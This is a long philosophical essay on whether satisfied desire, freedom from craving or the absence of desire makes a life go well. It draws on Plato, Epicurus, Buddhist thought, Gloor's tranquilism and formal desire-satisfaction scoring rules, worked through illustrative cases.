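The principle is a bigger problem for the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. One question for desire theorists is *when* a satisfied desire benefits someone. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, answers that it does only while she has the desire, what she desires is the case, and she is aware of both. He thinks that a thing benefits you at a time only if it matters to you then, so if you wanted to be an astronaut as a child but no longer do, becoming one now would not benefit you. He also favours the simple rule that the benefit at a given time equals the strength of the desire at that time.

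Forrester doesn't accept the death-of-desire principle, and adding it to his view would imply that no one ever benefits from anything. On his view, a person benefits from $p$ only if she desires $p$ and is aware that $p$. Being aware that $p$ involves believing it, and according to the principle, she doesn't desire what she believes to be the case. So she can never meet both conditions at the same time.

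Dropping the requirement of awareness leads to a different absurdity. Suppose Ada wants her brother's operation to succeed, with a strength of 5 each day. It succeeds early on Monday, and a letter telling her so arrives early on Friday. From Monday to Thursday she still wants it to succeed, and it has, so she gains 4 × 5 = 20. When she reads the letter on Friday, her desire ends and so does the benefit. If someone had telephoned first thing on Monday, she would have gained nothing, so her friends would do her a kindness by keeping the good news from her. If the theory does require awareness, she gains nothing whether they telephone or write. Bad news doesn't end desires in this way, because people go on wanting what they know they don't have. A desire theory that requires awareness could therefore imply a great many harms and hardly any benefits.

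Socrates's point about the future doesn't help here. Sam, watching the Falls, may want to still be watching them in a minute. But when that minute comes, he knows that he is watching them, so that desire ends and he has a new one about the minute after. He never both wants what he has and knows that he has it.

The desire theorist has two ways out. One is to give up the death-of-desire principle, or to restrict it to prospective desires. Ada then benefits from Friday onwards for as long as she prefers that her brother be well. Oddie remarks that it would be strange to make well-being depend on satisfied desires if there were no such desires. It would also be strange if someone who stops caring about a thing the moment she gets it, and so sounds disappointed, were in the same position as someone who is still glad to have it.

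The other response is to drop the requirement that a desire and its object exist at the same time, and let past desires count. Some philosophers say the benefit comes when the desired object exists. On their view, Otto benefits this morning from having built his boat, though he no longer cares about it. Forrester would object that this is like the case of the childhood astronaut, but that child lost interest, whereas Otto, if the principle is true, stopped wanting the boat because he had it. A desire theorist could count only past desires that ended in this way. She would still have to say how long the benefit lasts and how large it is, and she couldn't work out either from the strength of Otto's present desire, which is zero.

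Others hold that a person benefits at the time of the desire. On this view, Otto's years of planning went better for him because the boat was later finished, and he gains nothing more this morning. Forrester objects that someone might want company whenever he is alone and solitude whenever he has company. The view counts him as benefiting because he gets each of these at some time, although he never has either when he wants it.

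*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* defends a compromise for cases where a desire and its object don't overlap in time. You can benefit at the time of your desire if its object came earlier, but not if it comes later. This doesn't help Ada, because if she hears of the success at once, it comes only after her desire. The compromise would let her benefit from wanting something that had already happened, but by the principle she could want it only if she didn't know it had happened.

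Giving up the principle for preferences is easier to accept than any of these. The best support for the principle was the oddness of Sam's remark at Niagara, and the end of his prospective desire is enough to explain that.

### Saturated preferences

A mind has saturated preferences when all of them are satisfied and no change could satisfy them further. Is such a mind the same as one without preferences? If it is certain of what it has and of keeping it, it has no prospective desires, so it hopes for nothing and has no reason to do anything new. From the outside, it might look exactly like a mind that wants nothing.

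The difference appears when something threatens to change. Suppose two boatbuilders wake up with no plans, and someone offers to swap their boats for a pile of firewood. One refuses because he likes things as they are. The other doesn't mind either way. The first man has saturated preferences, which a change could frustrate but not satisfy any further. The second has no preferences at all. Otto is like the second man, since he didn't even want the day to continue. Getting everything he had hoped for doesn't explain how he came to have no preferences.

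## Is freedom from wanting a good state or an empty one?

Otto wants nothing, which could make his condition either enviable or empty. The disagreement goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, argues that we live best by letting our desires grow as strong as possible and having the means to satisfy them. Socrates replies that people must then be wrong to say that "those who want nothing are happy". Callicles agrees, saying that if they were right, stones and corpses would be the happiest of all.

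### Full jars and leaking jars

Socrates answers by comparing two men who own jars of wine, honey, milk and other things, all of them hard to come by. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he gives them no more thought. The other man's jars leak, and he must keep refilling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Socrates expects Callicles to agree that the first man is happier.

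Callicles disagrees. He says that a man whose jars are full has no pleasure left, which is what he meant by living like a stone, and that a pleasant life is one in which as much as possible flows in. Socrates replies that a great deal must then flow out as well, and compares this to the life of a plover, a bird known for drinking water and then ejecting it. He asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life. Callicles says yes, because saying no would mean giving up his position.

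The two of them are measuring different things. Socrates cares how full the jars are, and Callicles cares how fast they are filling. Suppose wine flows into a jar at a rate $f(t)$ and leaks out at a rate $e(t)$. Between times 0 and $T$, the level $L$ changes by

$$L(T) - L(0) = \int_0^T f(t)\,dt - \int_0^T e(t)\,dt.$$

If a leaking jar ends up as full as it began, as much has flowed in as has leaked out. So if each litre flowing in pleases the owner as much as each litre leaking out hurts him, his pleasure and pain cancel out however hard he works, and he has no more net pleasure than a stone. Callicles therefore needs filling to please more than emptying hurts. That may well be true, since a slight appetite before a good dinner hardly hurts, but he doesn't argue for it.

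Socrates's account is also incomplete. The man with full jars differs from a stone because he has wine and honey, but Socrates doesn't explain whether he ever enjoys them. If he does, Callicles is wrong to say that he has no pleasure, and if he doesn't, it is hard to see what good the full jars do him. Socrates also lets Callicles assume that pleasure comes only from filling up, which Epicurus later denied.

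### A life with neither pleasure nor pain

Plato took up the question again in the *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925). Socrates suggests that living things feel pain when something disturbs their natural condition, as when they dry out or overheat, and pleasure when that condition returns. *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* explains that he treats these changes as the causes of pain and pleasure, but only when the creature feels them, since slight changes go unnoticed.

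This helps Callicles a little. A jar that leaks too slowly for its owner to notice, but fills fast enough for him to enjoy, would give him pleasure without pain. Later in the dialogue, Socrates accepts that some pleasures are like this, such as the pleasure of fragrant smells.

It also follows that a creature undergoing no noticeable change feels neither pleasure nor pain. Socrates concludes that there are three kinds of life: pleasant, painful and neutral. He thinks people who claim that nothing is more pleasant than living without pain have confused the neutral life with the pleasant one. He compares the neutral life to something that is neither gold nor silver and cannot turn into either. He also mentions thinkers who deny that pleasures exist and hold that what people call pleasure is only an escape from pain. He doesn't accept their view, but he thinks their distaste for pleasure is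 worth learning from.

Even if the neutral life is not pleasant, it might still be good. Socrates tests this by asking a young man called Protarchus whether anyone would choose to have complete wisdom, knowledge and memory but no pleasure or pain. Protarchus says that neither he nor anyone else would want such a life. He also rejects a life of intense pleasure without intelligence, which Socrates compares to the life of an oyster. They agree that the good must be sufficient by itself, so neither pleasure alone nor wisdom alone can be the good.

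Soon afterwards, though, Socrates suggests that the neutral life may be the most divine of all, because the gods probably feel neither joy nor its opposite. The two passages are compatible if a life can suit a god without suiting a human being. Socrates hints at this when he says that the objection to his own mind may not apply to a divine one.

Protarchus's refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because he likes pleasure and judges the neutral life as someone who would miss it. A person living that life would not miss pleasure, but her contentment would prove no more than his refusal does, since both reflect what the chooser happens to want. Plato's nephew Speusippus, by contrast, thought pleasure and pain were opposite evils and that the good lay midway between them, according to the Roman writer Aulus Gellius in *Noctes Atticae* (1927).

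### Epicurus on being free from pain

Epicurus (341–270 BCE) agreed with Callicles that the good life is the pleasant one, but he thought that a person who needs nothing is as happy as a person can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), he held that happiness results from having no bodily pain and no mental disturbance. He could accept both Callicles' claim and his own because he did not believe in a neutral state between pleasure and pain. He thought that a living, feeling being that is free from pain is already in pleasure.

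Epicurus wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that everything we do aims at freedom from pain and fear. Once we have it, he argued, we don't need to look for anything else, because we feel a need for pleasure only when its absence pains us. In one of his short maxims he added that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, after which it can vary but not increase. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius copied the letter into *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives that R. D. Hicks translated in 1925. Diogenes also reports that Epicurus thought the gods enjoy a happiness that nothing could add to.

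Epicurus distinguished two kinds of pleasure. Static (or "katastematic") pleasure is the pleasure of a settled condition. In the body it is freedom from distress (*aponia*), and in the mind it is tranquillity (*ataraxia*). Kinetic pleasure involves movement, and his examples were joy and delight. O'Keefe (2015), in *Hedonistic Theories of Well Being in Antiquity*, illustrates the difference with a meal. The sensation of eating while hungry is a kinetic pleasure, and no longer being hungry is a static one.

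Epicureans still want some things. Epicurus divided desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are groundless, such as the desire for fame. He advised people to get rid of the groundless ones and keep the necessary ones, which are easy to satisfy. He wrote that bread and water give the greatest pleasure to someone who is hungry.

It is less obvious why freedom from pain should count as a pleasure. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, the Roman Epicurean Torquatus gives this argument.

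1. When we are free from pain, we rejoice in that freedom.
2. Whatever we rejoice in is a pleasure.
3. So freedom from pain is a pleasure.

Torquatus adds that anyone who is aware of his own condition must be either in pleasure or in pain. He also tells a joke about a statue in Athens of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who sits with one hand stretched out. The statue is supposed to be asking, "Does your hand want anything at the moment?" The joke's argument is that the hand wants nothing, but would want pleasure if pleasure were good, so pleasure is not good. Torquatus thinks this is a fair argument against people who believe that pleasure is always a tickling of the senses, but not against Epicurus, because the hand is free from pain and so already has the highest pleasure. Like Socrates in the *Symposium*, Torquatus assumes that nothing wants what it already has.

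The problem with the main argument is its second premise. A woman may rejoice in her country's prosperity, but the pleasure is her rejoicing, since prosperity is not a feeling. Similarly, when someone rejoices at being free from pain, the pleasure seems to be the joy, not the freedom. Epicurus classed joy as kinetic, so the argument doesn't show that there is a separate static pleasure. The first premise also doesn't apply to everyone. Otto is in no pain on his desireless morning, but he need not be glad of it.

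### The sleeper and the corpse

The Cyrenaics, a rival school that traced its teaching to Socrates's follower Aristippus, thought that Epicurus had mistaken a neutral state for a pleasant one. According to Diogenes Laertius, they held that pleasure is a smooth motion and pain a rough one. Since being without pain is not a motion, they did not count it as a pleasure, and they compared it to the condition of someone asleep. The Christian writer Clement of Alexandria reports in *The Stromata* that the followers of Anniceris, a later branch of the school, called it the condition of a dead man. They objected that people also rejoice in friendship and honours, not merely in the end of some pain.

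O'Keefe thinks the comparison with a corpse is unfair. A corpse has no pain or anxiety, but it is not tranquil and takes no delight in being free from fear. Although Epicurus defined static pleasures negatively, they are positive mental states, and they are pleasures only if the person is aware of them. This is a good answer to the corpse comparison, and it also covers someone in a dreamless sleep.

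But if static pleasure requires delight in being free from pain, a person could be awake and free from pain without feeling any, and so be in the neutral state that Epicurus denied. An Epicurean would have to insist that Otto is either quietly enjoying his morning or slightly troubled by something. Delight also comes in degrees, so it is puzzling that the pleasure should reach its limit as soon as the pain has gone. O'Keefe himself grants that the reason for this limit is not entirely clear, and that the role of kinetic pleasures in the happiest life is also unclear.

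Scholars disagree about how much Epicurus included under static pleasure, and this affects how empty his ideal seems. *Ataraxia* literally means not being disturbed. *Epicurus on the Mental Telos* (2020) explains that the negative word encourages an "analgesic" reading, on which pleasure is simply the absence of pain. The Cyrenaics would have a strong case against that view.

Other readings are less bleak. Suppose a woman drinks until she is no longer thirsty, and then smells a rose. On the older reading, which *Philosophies of Happiness* (2017) traces mainly to a passage in Cicero, her pleasure in drinking is kinetic and the state of having had enough is static. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, disagrees about the drinking. He argues that the body's kinetic pleasures are unnecessary extras, such as sweet smells, not the pleasures of restoring what it lacks. *Epicurus' "Kinetic"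 and "Katastematic" Pleasures. A Reappraisal* also treats the smell of the rose as kinetic, but classes both drinking and having had enough as static, because both have to do with removing pain.

In *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, Arenson (2009) takes almost the opposite view, reading Epicurus as responding to the *Philebus*. On her reading, drinking is a kinetic pleasure because it restores the body's natural functioning, while static pleasure is that functioning itself when it is free from pain. Static pleasure then includes any painless feeling, even an everyday pleasure of taste or smell, so the woman's enjoyment of the rose is part of her static pleasure.

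On all these readings, the painless state is static. But if Arenson is right, it can be full of tastes and smells, which makes it clearly different from being dead. Epicurus then has a good answer to Callicles, though it depends on what a healthy creature feels and not on the mere fact that it wants nothing.

### Thirst, clinging and wholesome wishes

The Buddha taught that life is suffering and that its source is craving (*taṇhā* in Pāli, which also means "thirst"). In *Better to Be a Renunciant*, Fink (2013) points out that there seem to be two ways to reach a state without desire, fulfilling every desire or giving them all up. Otto took the first way. Fink thinks Buddhists have four reasons to believe that this way fails. New desires keep replacing the old ones, we eventually lose whatever we get, the satisfaction fades even while we still have the thing, and getting what we want requires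 control over people and events that we do not have. These reasons count against *lasting* fulfilment, so they don't show that Otto's morning is impossible.

The second way is renunciation. Fink argues that never having a craving is no worse, and often better, than having one. An unsatisfied craving leaves you worse off than if you had never had it, and satisfying a craving only fills a gap that the craving itself created. Even if we ignore the damage to health, a smoker who gets a cigarette is no better off than a person who never wanted one.

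One objection is that drinking is more enjoyable when you are thirsty. According to Fink, Diogenes of Sinope put off eating and drinking to enjoy them more. Fink replies that nobody would hit his own hand with a hammer for the pleasure of feeling the pain fade. He thinks relief is never more pleasant than the preceding discomfort was unpleasant, so there is no net gain. He says the same of a patient relieved by a medical test result, since the relief may last only a moment after weeks of worry.

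This assumption would leave the man with the leaking jars at zero, and it is probably too strong. Although worry over a medical test supports Fink's view, a walk that gives you an appetite for lunch supports Callicles's. Fink's more useful point is that people can enjoy a meal, some music or an evening with friends without having craved it beforehand. Giving up craving therefore need not mean giving up pleasure, though Callicles assumed it did.

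Fink accepts that we can, in a sense, desire what we already have. He connects this with *upādāna*, or clinging, which is directed at what we have, whereas craving is directed at what we lack. Clinging brings fear because we will eventually lose everything we have. The boatbuilder refused to swap his boat for firewood because he liked things as they were. If he dreads losing the boat, he is clinging to it. But Fink thinks we can also appreciate a thing without clinging to it, and the boatbuilder might refuse a bad bargain because he appreciates his boat in this way.

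The Buddhist ideal, as Fink describes it, still includes some wanting. He grants that without any desires we would never do anything, but recommends acting without attachment to the goal, as when someone sets out for a walk with a destination in mind but doesn't care whether she gets there.

Pāli texts also use the word *chanda*, which can mean desire, zeal or the wish to do something. It covers both sensual desire, which hinders meditation, and the determination to develop good states of mind, which is part of right effort. Everyone agrees that craving ends with awakening, but whether wholesome *chanda* also ends is a matter of interpretation.

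In a discourse in the *Saṃyutta Nikāya*, the brahmin Uṇṇābha objects to the Buddha's disciple Ānanda that nobody could get rid of desire (*chanda*) by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park they are in, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha says it did. Ānanda replies that the desire for awakening likewise subsides in someone who has attained it. His reasoning closely resembles the death-of-desire principle.

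Ānanda's example shows only that a desire to arrive somewhere ends on arrival, not that an awakened person has no *chanda* left. Uṇṇābha presumably still had other desires when he got to the park. The Buddha is said to have taught for decades after his awakening, and on one interpretation he did so out of a wholesome wish to help, without thirst or clinging. The later scholastic tradition known as the Abhidhamma supports this reading, since it treats *chanda* as neither good nor bad in itself. If this reading is right, Otto is not a model of awakening, because he has no wish for anyone's good, not even his daughter's.

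A related disagreement concerns what makes the awakened state good. Fink describes happiness as a lasting sense of fullness and inner peace, which sounds like something positive. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) reports a more austere account from the philosopher Daniel Breyer (2015), who reads the Pāli tradition as holding that well-being consists in the ending of *dukkha*, or suffering and dissatisfaction. Other things are good for us only if they help to end it. On this account, peace matters because it excludes dissatisfaction, not because it is a further good.

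### Tranquilism

Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to set out a more exact theory. The theory covers the value of experiences, not everything that might matter in a life. Its central claim is that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change.

A craving, in this sense, is a conscious need to change something about one's present experience. It can begin with the thought of an experience one is not having, as when a smoker imagines a cigarette, or with something bothersome in the present one, from the pressure of a tight shoe to agony. A stronger craving makes the moment worse. Gloor accepts the surprising consequence that pain is not bad for a person who has no need for it to stop. People with pain asymbolia report something like this, saying that they feel pain but it doesn't bother them.

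Most desires are not cravings. A student may want a degree because it fits her goals, without feeling any urgent need to change her present experience. Gloor calls standing desires like hers preferences, and he would say that she has a desire based on reflection when she is thinking about the degree. A person without cravings could therefore have many desires in the sense that matters to desire theorists, and some of them could be frustrated.

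A craving is also never satisfied while it lasts, because it is a need for the present experience to be different. Suppose you are at work and long to be at the beach. A minute later, a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation and you forget about the beach. You haven't got what you craved, but the problem has gone. Gloor concludes that what matters is losing the craving rather than getting its object.

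The contrast with hedonism is easy to put in symbols. If $p(m)$ and $q(m)$ are the amounts of pleasure and pain in a moment $m$, and $c(m)$ is the total strength of the cravings in it, then in the simplest versions

$$V_{\text{hedonism}}(m) = p(m) - q(m), \qquad V_{\text{tranquilism}}(m) = -c(m).$$

Tranquilism puts zero at the top of its scale, whereas hedonism always leaves room above it. Gloor thinks experiences range only from perfect to increasingly flawed, so zero on the tranquilist's scale means a perfect experience rather than one that is neutral between good and bad.

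For Gloor, contentment without intense pleasure is already perfect. His examples include meditative tranquillity and "flow", the absorption people feel when stimulating work or music takes up all their attention. These states may well feel pleasant, but he argues that more pleasure would not improve them, because they include no desire for change.

A tranquilist still has good reason to seek pleasure, but for relief rather than for its own sake. In ordinary life something is nearly always bothering us slightly, such as thirst, boredom or an uncomfortable chair. Strong pleasure fills our attention so completely that we stop noticing these things, and then they are no longer part of the experience. It also prevents new cravings from arising.

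To make this seem natural, Gloor imagines you half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. You learn that if you got up and walked through the cold for a minute, you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, which you would then forget. You might go because you value pleasure on reflection, or because the thought of it makes you crave it. But Gloor thinks that if you are perfectly comfortable, it would also be fine to stay in bed.

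Apathy in severe depression looks like a counterexample to Gloor's view, because the person is miserable but inert. Gloor replies that this state contains an urgent need to feel different. Someone happily planning a holiday is an easier case for him. She imagines something she doesn't yet have, but she doesn't crave to feel different, because imagining the holiday already puts her in a good mood.

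### Minimalist views of well-being

Ajantaival places tranquilism in a wider family of "minimalist" views, which all hold that nothing is good for a person except by preventing or reducing what is bad for her. Some minimalists think the bad things are unpleasant feelings, others think they are cravings, and antifrustrationists think they are frustrated preferences. An objective list theory can also be made minimalist. Magnus Vinding suggests treating a lack of autonomy as something that makes a life go worse, while full autonomy only brings it up to an untroubled level.

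Ajantaival's main argument is against the idea that enough good things can always make up for bad ones in the same life. That idea would imply that a "rollercoaster" life with long stretches of unbearable agony goes better than a completely untroubled one, as long as it also contains enough pleasure of a kind that relieves nobody's distress. Many people find this implication hard to accept.

But one can reject it without becoming a minimalist. A person might think that pleasure is good in itself but deny that any amount of it could make up for agony. Ajantaival mentions views like this, on which pleasure cannot compensate for suffering or severe suffering takes absolute priority. On these views, if two lives contain no suffering, the one with more pleasure could still be better. So the rollercoaster case gives us a reason to avoid agony, but no reason to think that calm is the best possible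 state.

Ajantaival also outlines an Epicurean version, in which kinetic pleasure is the active removal of a pain, static pleasure is the contentment that follows, and what people take to be positive pleasure is relief. The thinkers in the *Philebus* who called pleasures escapes from pain held a similar view. This version relies on the older reading of Epicurus, and Konstan's examples of sweet smells count against it. The woman who smells a rose when she is no longer thirsty does not seem to be getting relief from anything. A minimalist could say that she was very slightly bored before, or that the rose makes her experience different without making it better.

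### Isn't bliss better than calm?

Most people's first objection to this view is that the best moments of life seem better than merely being at ease. Gloor uses the example of pizza and potatoes. Many people enjoy pizza more, so it would be odd if eating it were never the better experience. He replies that this comparison is made from outside the experience. Someone happily absorbed in her potatoes isn't thinking about pizza, and nothing about her meal bothers her, so from the inside it is flawless.

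That is true, but it may not be enough. Ines, on her island without music, doesn't feel that anything is missing either, yet it seems possible that music would make her life better. Gloor could answer that people can miss out on careers and friendships without noticing, but that the value of an experience depends entirely on how it feels to the person having it. A hedonist can accept that last claim and say that bliss and calm do feel different, the difference being that bliss feels better.

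Gloor also replies that much of the appeal of life's great occasions, such as holding one's newborn child or reuniting with someone after years apart, comes from what they mean to the person. If a scientist produced the same feelings with fake memories, the experiences would lose much of their appeal. This seems right, and it explains why tranquilism sounds worse when we think about childbirth than when we think about dinner. But the fake reunion might still seem better than an hour of sitting calmly in a chair, and the dispute is about that remaining difference.

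A third reply is that we may misjudge what calm is like. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Gloor quotes, suggests that the states people report as neutral are often slightly unpleasant, with faint boredom or worry in the background. If so, when we compare bliss with calm, we are comparing it with mild discomfort, which would explain why bliss seems better. Ajantaival similarly suggests that we may mistake a reduction in discomfort for a positive good. This could explain away much of the ordinary preference for pleasure. But it doesn't show that bliss is no better than perfect calm, because it would apply equally well if perfect calm were only the midpoint between suffering and bliss and most of us had rarely reached it.

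To compare the feelings alone, suppose a nurse can give a patient an hour of bliss or an hour of complete calm. Neither has side effects, and the patient will crave nothing during either hour, will remember neither and has no view about which would be better. A hedonist would choose the bliss, but a tranquilist who considers only the patient's experience would have no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that the hour of bliss also contains a tiny craving, such as a wish for a softer pillow. The formula above then ranks the hour of calm higher, however great the bliss. Gloor might reply that someone in real bliss wouldn't be bothered by the pillow, and perhaps that is usually true. But if bliss and a craving can ever occur together, the theory ranks the most delightful hour of someone's life below an hour of looking contentedly at a wall. That is harder to believe than the claim that the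 two hours are equally good.

Gloor doesn't claim to have a proof. He allows that someone could accept much of his description of how pleasure and craving work and still judge that being very happy is better than being a little happy. He also suspects that people who rarely have strong cravings, or who often feel driven by excitement, will find tranquilism less appealing. His examples do support the claim that an untroubled person has no complaint, but a hedonist can agree and still think the person could be better off.

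### Does the calm have to be felt?

Epicurus, Fink, Breyer and Gloor all think that a person is better off without craving, but none of them has to claim that she should have no desires at all. Epicurus kept the desire for food, Fink allows desires that lead to action, and Gloor doesn't object to preferences and goals. The good condition they describe therefore covers more than Otto's, since someone could be free from craving and still want her daughter to do well.

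Philosophers disagree about whether a person who wants nothing must also be conscious to be in a good state. On O'Keefe's reading of Epicurus, she must be, because tranquillity is a pleasure and nobody has a pleasure without being aware of it. The fullness and inner peace that Fink describes also sound like things a person must feel. On these views, a dreamless sleeper is not enjoying the highest good, even though she has no cravings.

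Gloor takes the opposite view. His definition of tranquilism covers only moments of experience, so it doesn't strictly apply to sleep or death. But he thinks the natural extension is to count unconsciousness as equal to the best experiences, since there is no problem if nobody experiences one. He uses this to defend Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us. Critics object that death deprives people of good experiences, but if even the best experiences are no better than unconsciousness, losing them doesn't make death bad. Gloor adds that death may still be bad because it thwarts a person's goals, which tranquilism doesn't assess.

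Roger Thisdell, a meditator whose view Ajantaival describes, holds that every experience contains some disturbance, which he calls "contraction", and that it disappears completely only when experience stops. If he is right, no conscious state could be perfectly calm, and unconsciousness would be better than the most peaceful meditation.

Callicles' remark about stones is awkward for a view on which being unconscious is as good as being content, though not for an Epicurean who insists that tranquillity has to be felt. Gloor can reply that he is comparing states a person might be in, and that a stone is not a person. But he still has to say that, as far as experience goes, Otto would lose nothing by sleeping through his painless morning, even if he would have enjoyed it.

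## Is a satisfied desire better than no desire?

Gloor's theory is about cravings, whereas desire theorists count every intrinsic desire, felt or not, so they need their own account of what Otto lost when he stopped wanting things. On the day of the launch he wanted a boat of his own design, and he had one. This morning he still has the boat but no longer wants it. Desire theorists agree that he is better off with that desire satisfied than frustrated, but they disagree about how either state compares with not having the desire.

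The point they agree on settles very little. Hemmerich (2023) observes in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that people form and lose desires all the time, and that getting one thing often makes them want another. A woman who buys the piano she longed for may immediately want lessons. To work out whether she is better off overall, a desire theorist has to put a value on the new desire as well as the old one.

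### A credit, a cancelled debt, or neither

Heathwood defends the simplest answer, that a satisfied desire is better than no desire. His formula, quoted in Dietz's *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (2023), is that the better of two lives is the one with the greater balance of desire satisfaction over frustration. A satisfied desire adds to that balance, a frustrated one subtracts from it, and an absent one does neither. On this view, Otto was better off when he still wanted his boat.

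In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal, a view he calls antifrustrationism. He writes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). Peter Singer once compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. Someone who borrows ten pounds and pays it back is no richer than someone who never borrowed. On this view Otto has lost nothing, though it was still important for him to get the boat while he wanted it.

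Handfield (2011) argues in *Absent Desires* that a satisfied desire and an absent one are, other things being equal, incommensurate, so neither is better and they are not equally good either. This differs from antifrustrationism, which treats them as equally good, and the difference matters when one option improves slightly. Suppose Lena could come to love cricket and watch a match every week, or could never care about it. If these options were equal in value, loving cricket and watching slightly better matches would be better than never caring. If they are incommensurate, it need not be, just as a small pay rise need not settle a hard choice between two careers.

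Such views face a standard worry, which John Broome calls greedy neutrality. Suppose that cricket also gives Lena one small frustrated desire, because her team never wins the cup. Taken alone, that desire makes her life worse, and on Handfield's view the satisfied desires don't make it better. Yet having all these desires together may be incommensurate with not caring about cricket, in which case something supposedly neutral has offset something bad. Handfield argues that his view avoids this worry. In Lena's case the result is rather attractive anyway, since an antifrustrationist has to say that cricket has harmed her because her team never wins the cup, which is hard to believe.

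### Scoring four lives

Hemmerich sets out four rules for turning a person's desires into a level of welfare. Write $D(x)$ for the strength of her desire for $x$, and $S(x)$ for how far it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. Leaving aversions aside, the rules are

$$\text{totalism: } \sum_x D(x)\,S(x) \qquad\qquad \text{differentialism: } \sum_x D(x)\,\big[2S(x)-1\big]$$

$$\text{proportionalism: } \frac{\sum_x D(x)\,S(x)}{\sum_x D(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{antifrustrationism: } -\sum_x D(x)\,\big[1-S(x)\big]$$

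Differentialism measures welfare by Heathwood's balance, which is satisfaction minus frustration, while proportionalism measures it by the share of desires that are satisfied. The table applies the rules to four lives, assuming that all desires are equally strong and that each is either wholly satisfied or wholly frustrated.

| Life | Satisfied | Frustrated | Total satisfied | Balance | Frustrations only | Satisfied share |
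|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| C | 100 | 5 | 100 | 95 | −5 | about 0.95 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 0.9 |

If we count only satisfied desires, B, the being without desires, comes last, and nobody can do worse, because frustrated desires don't lower the score. A person with a thousand frustrated desires and no satisfied ones would tie with B, which is a good reason to prefer the balance, meaning satisfied desires minus frustrated ones. B is also last of these four on the balance, but it would come ahead of someone with two satisfied desires and three frustrated ones.

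If we count only frustrations, B ties with A for first place, and C comes last. If we rank by the share of desires satisfied, A comes first, then C, then D, while B, like the stone, can't be ranked. Whether B has a level of welfare at all is a further question. On Handfield's view, B can't be ranked against A either, but this is because both lives have value and their values can't be compared.

Life C, with a hundred satisfied desires and five frustrated ones, is the hardest case for the antifrustrationist, because most people would much rather have it than want nothing. Singer suggested setting a baseline, so that a life counts as bad only when its frustrations exceed a certain amount. With a baseline of 6, the scores become 6, 6, 1 and 5. Every life is now above zero, but the order is the same and C is still last. Hemmerich reports that Singer conceded that the baseline seems ad hoc.

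The rules also differ on whether getting what you want is better than ceasing to want it. If D's one frustrated desire comes true, D's balance rises from 8 to 10, but if the desire simply disappears, the balance rises only to 9. If we count only frustrations, D's total falls to 0 either way. Hemmerich uses a case of this kind against antifrustrationism. Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, which will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Because the pill removes the frustration without risk, an antifrustrationist who considers only Beth's welfare should recommend it, which seems absurd.

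Hemmerich thinks the other three rules avoid this result, but proportionalism doesn't always. Suppose Beth wants freedom with a strength of 10, and all her other desires, with a combined strength of 8, are satisfied wherever she lives. The pill gives her a perfect share of 1. A successful escape also gives her 1, but a failed one leaves her with 8/18, so proportionalism favours the pill if there is any risk of failure. The balance does better. It gives 8 for the pill, 18 for a successful escape and −2 for a failed one, so it favours the tunnel if her chance of success is more than half, but still favours the pill if her chance is less than that.

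Depression raises a similar problem. Hemmerich imagines Anna, who has lost every desire except the desire to lie in bed all day, and that desire is satisfied. Proportionalists and antifrustrationists have to give her the best possible score. The other two rules put her only slightly above zero, which is more believable, though perhaps still too high.

Aversions complicate this. If we treat an aversion as a desire with negative strength, the balance formula implies that you would benefit from forming a strong aversion to eating blue apples, since you will never have to eat one. Proportionalists face a stranger problem. Someone who has only aversions, all of them to things that are happening, scores −1, and forming a frustrated desire would raise her score by enlarging the denominator. It may be best to treat an aversion as a desire that something not be the case, though the blue apple case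 remains a problem, as discussed later.

### Existing desires and new ones

John Rawls objected that anyone who values the satisfaction of desire must be ready to give up old convictions and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. In 1989 Brian Barry replied that this misreads the view, which holds that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have. He suggested that those who hold it are "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

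Dietz builds on Barry's slogan. On what he calls the proactive view, a person benefits directly from acquiring a new satisfied desire. On the reactive view, we can benefit her only by satisfying desires that she already has, in some sense. The balance and totalism are both proactive rules. Antifrustrationism is one reactive view, but there may be others.

The most natural argument for the proactive view comes from friendship. Heathwood points out that we benefit people by introducing them to a food or hobby that they come to love and that does them no harm. Dietz adds that a person who cares about very little seems to be missing something important.

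A reactive theorist can answer the first example by pointing out that someone who takes up birdwatching usually already wanted to enjoy her weekends and have things to talk about, so the hobby satisfies old desires as well as creating new ones. She also gets pleasure from it, and a hedonist would say that this is the whole benefit. But a person who cares about nothing has no old desires for a hobby to satisfy. On the reactive view, then, Otto's daughter would do him no good by getting him interested in birds, which is hard to accept.

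Dietz has two more arguments on the proactive side. The first is that it seems harmful to give someone a new desire that will be frustrated, which is some reason to think it is beneficial to give her one that will be satisfied. This reason is fairly weak, since an antifrustrationist denies that symmetry. The second is that dying seems very bad for a newborn baby, a carefree teenager or a heartbroken lover who could have gone on to have a good life, though they may have no significant desires about the distant future. If only existing desires count, it is hard to explain how much they would lose.

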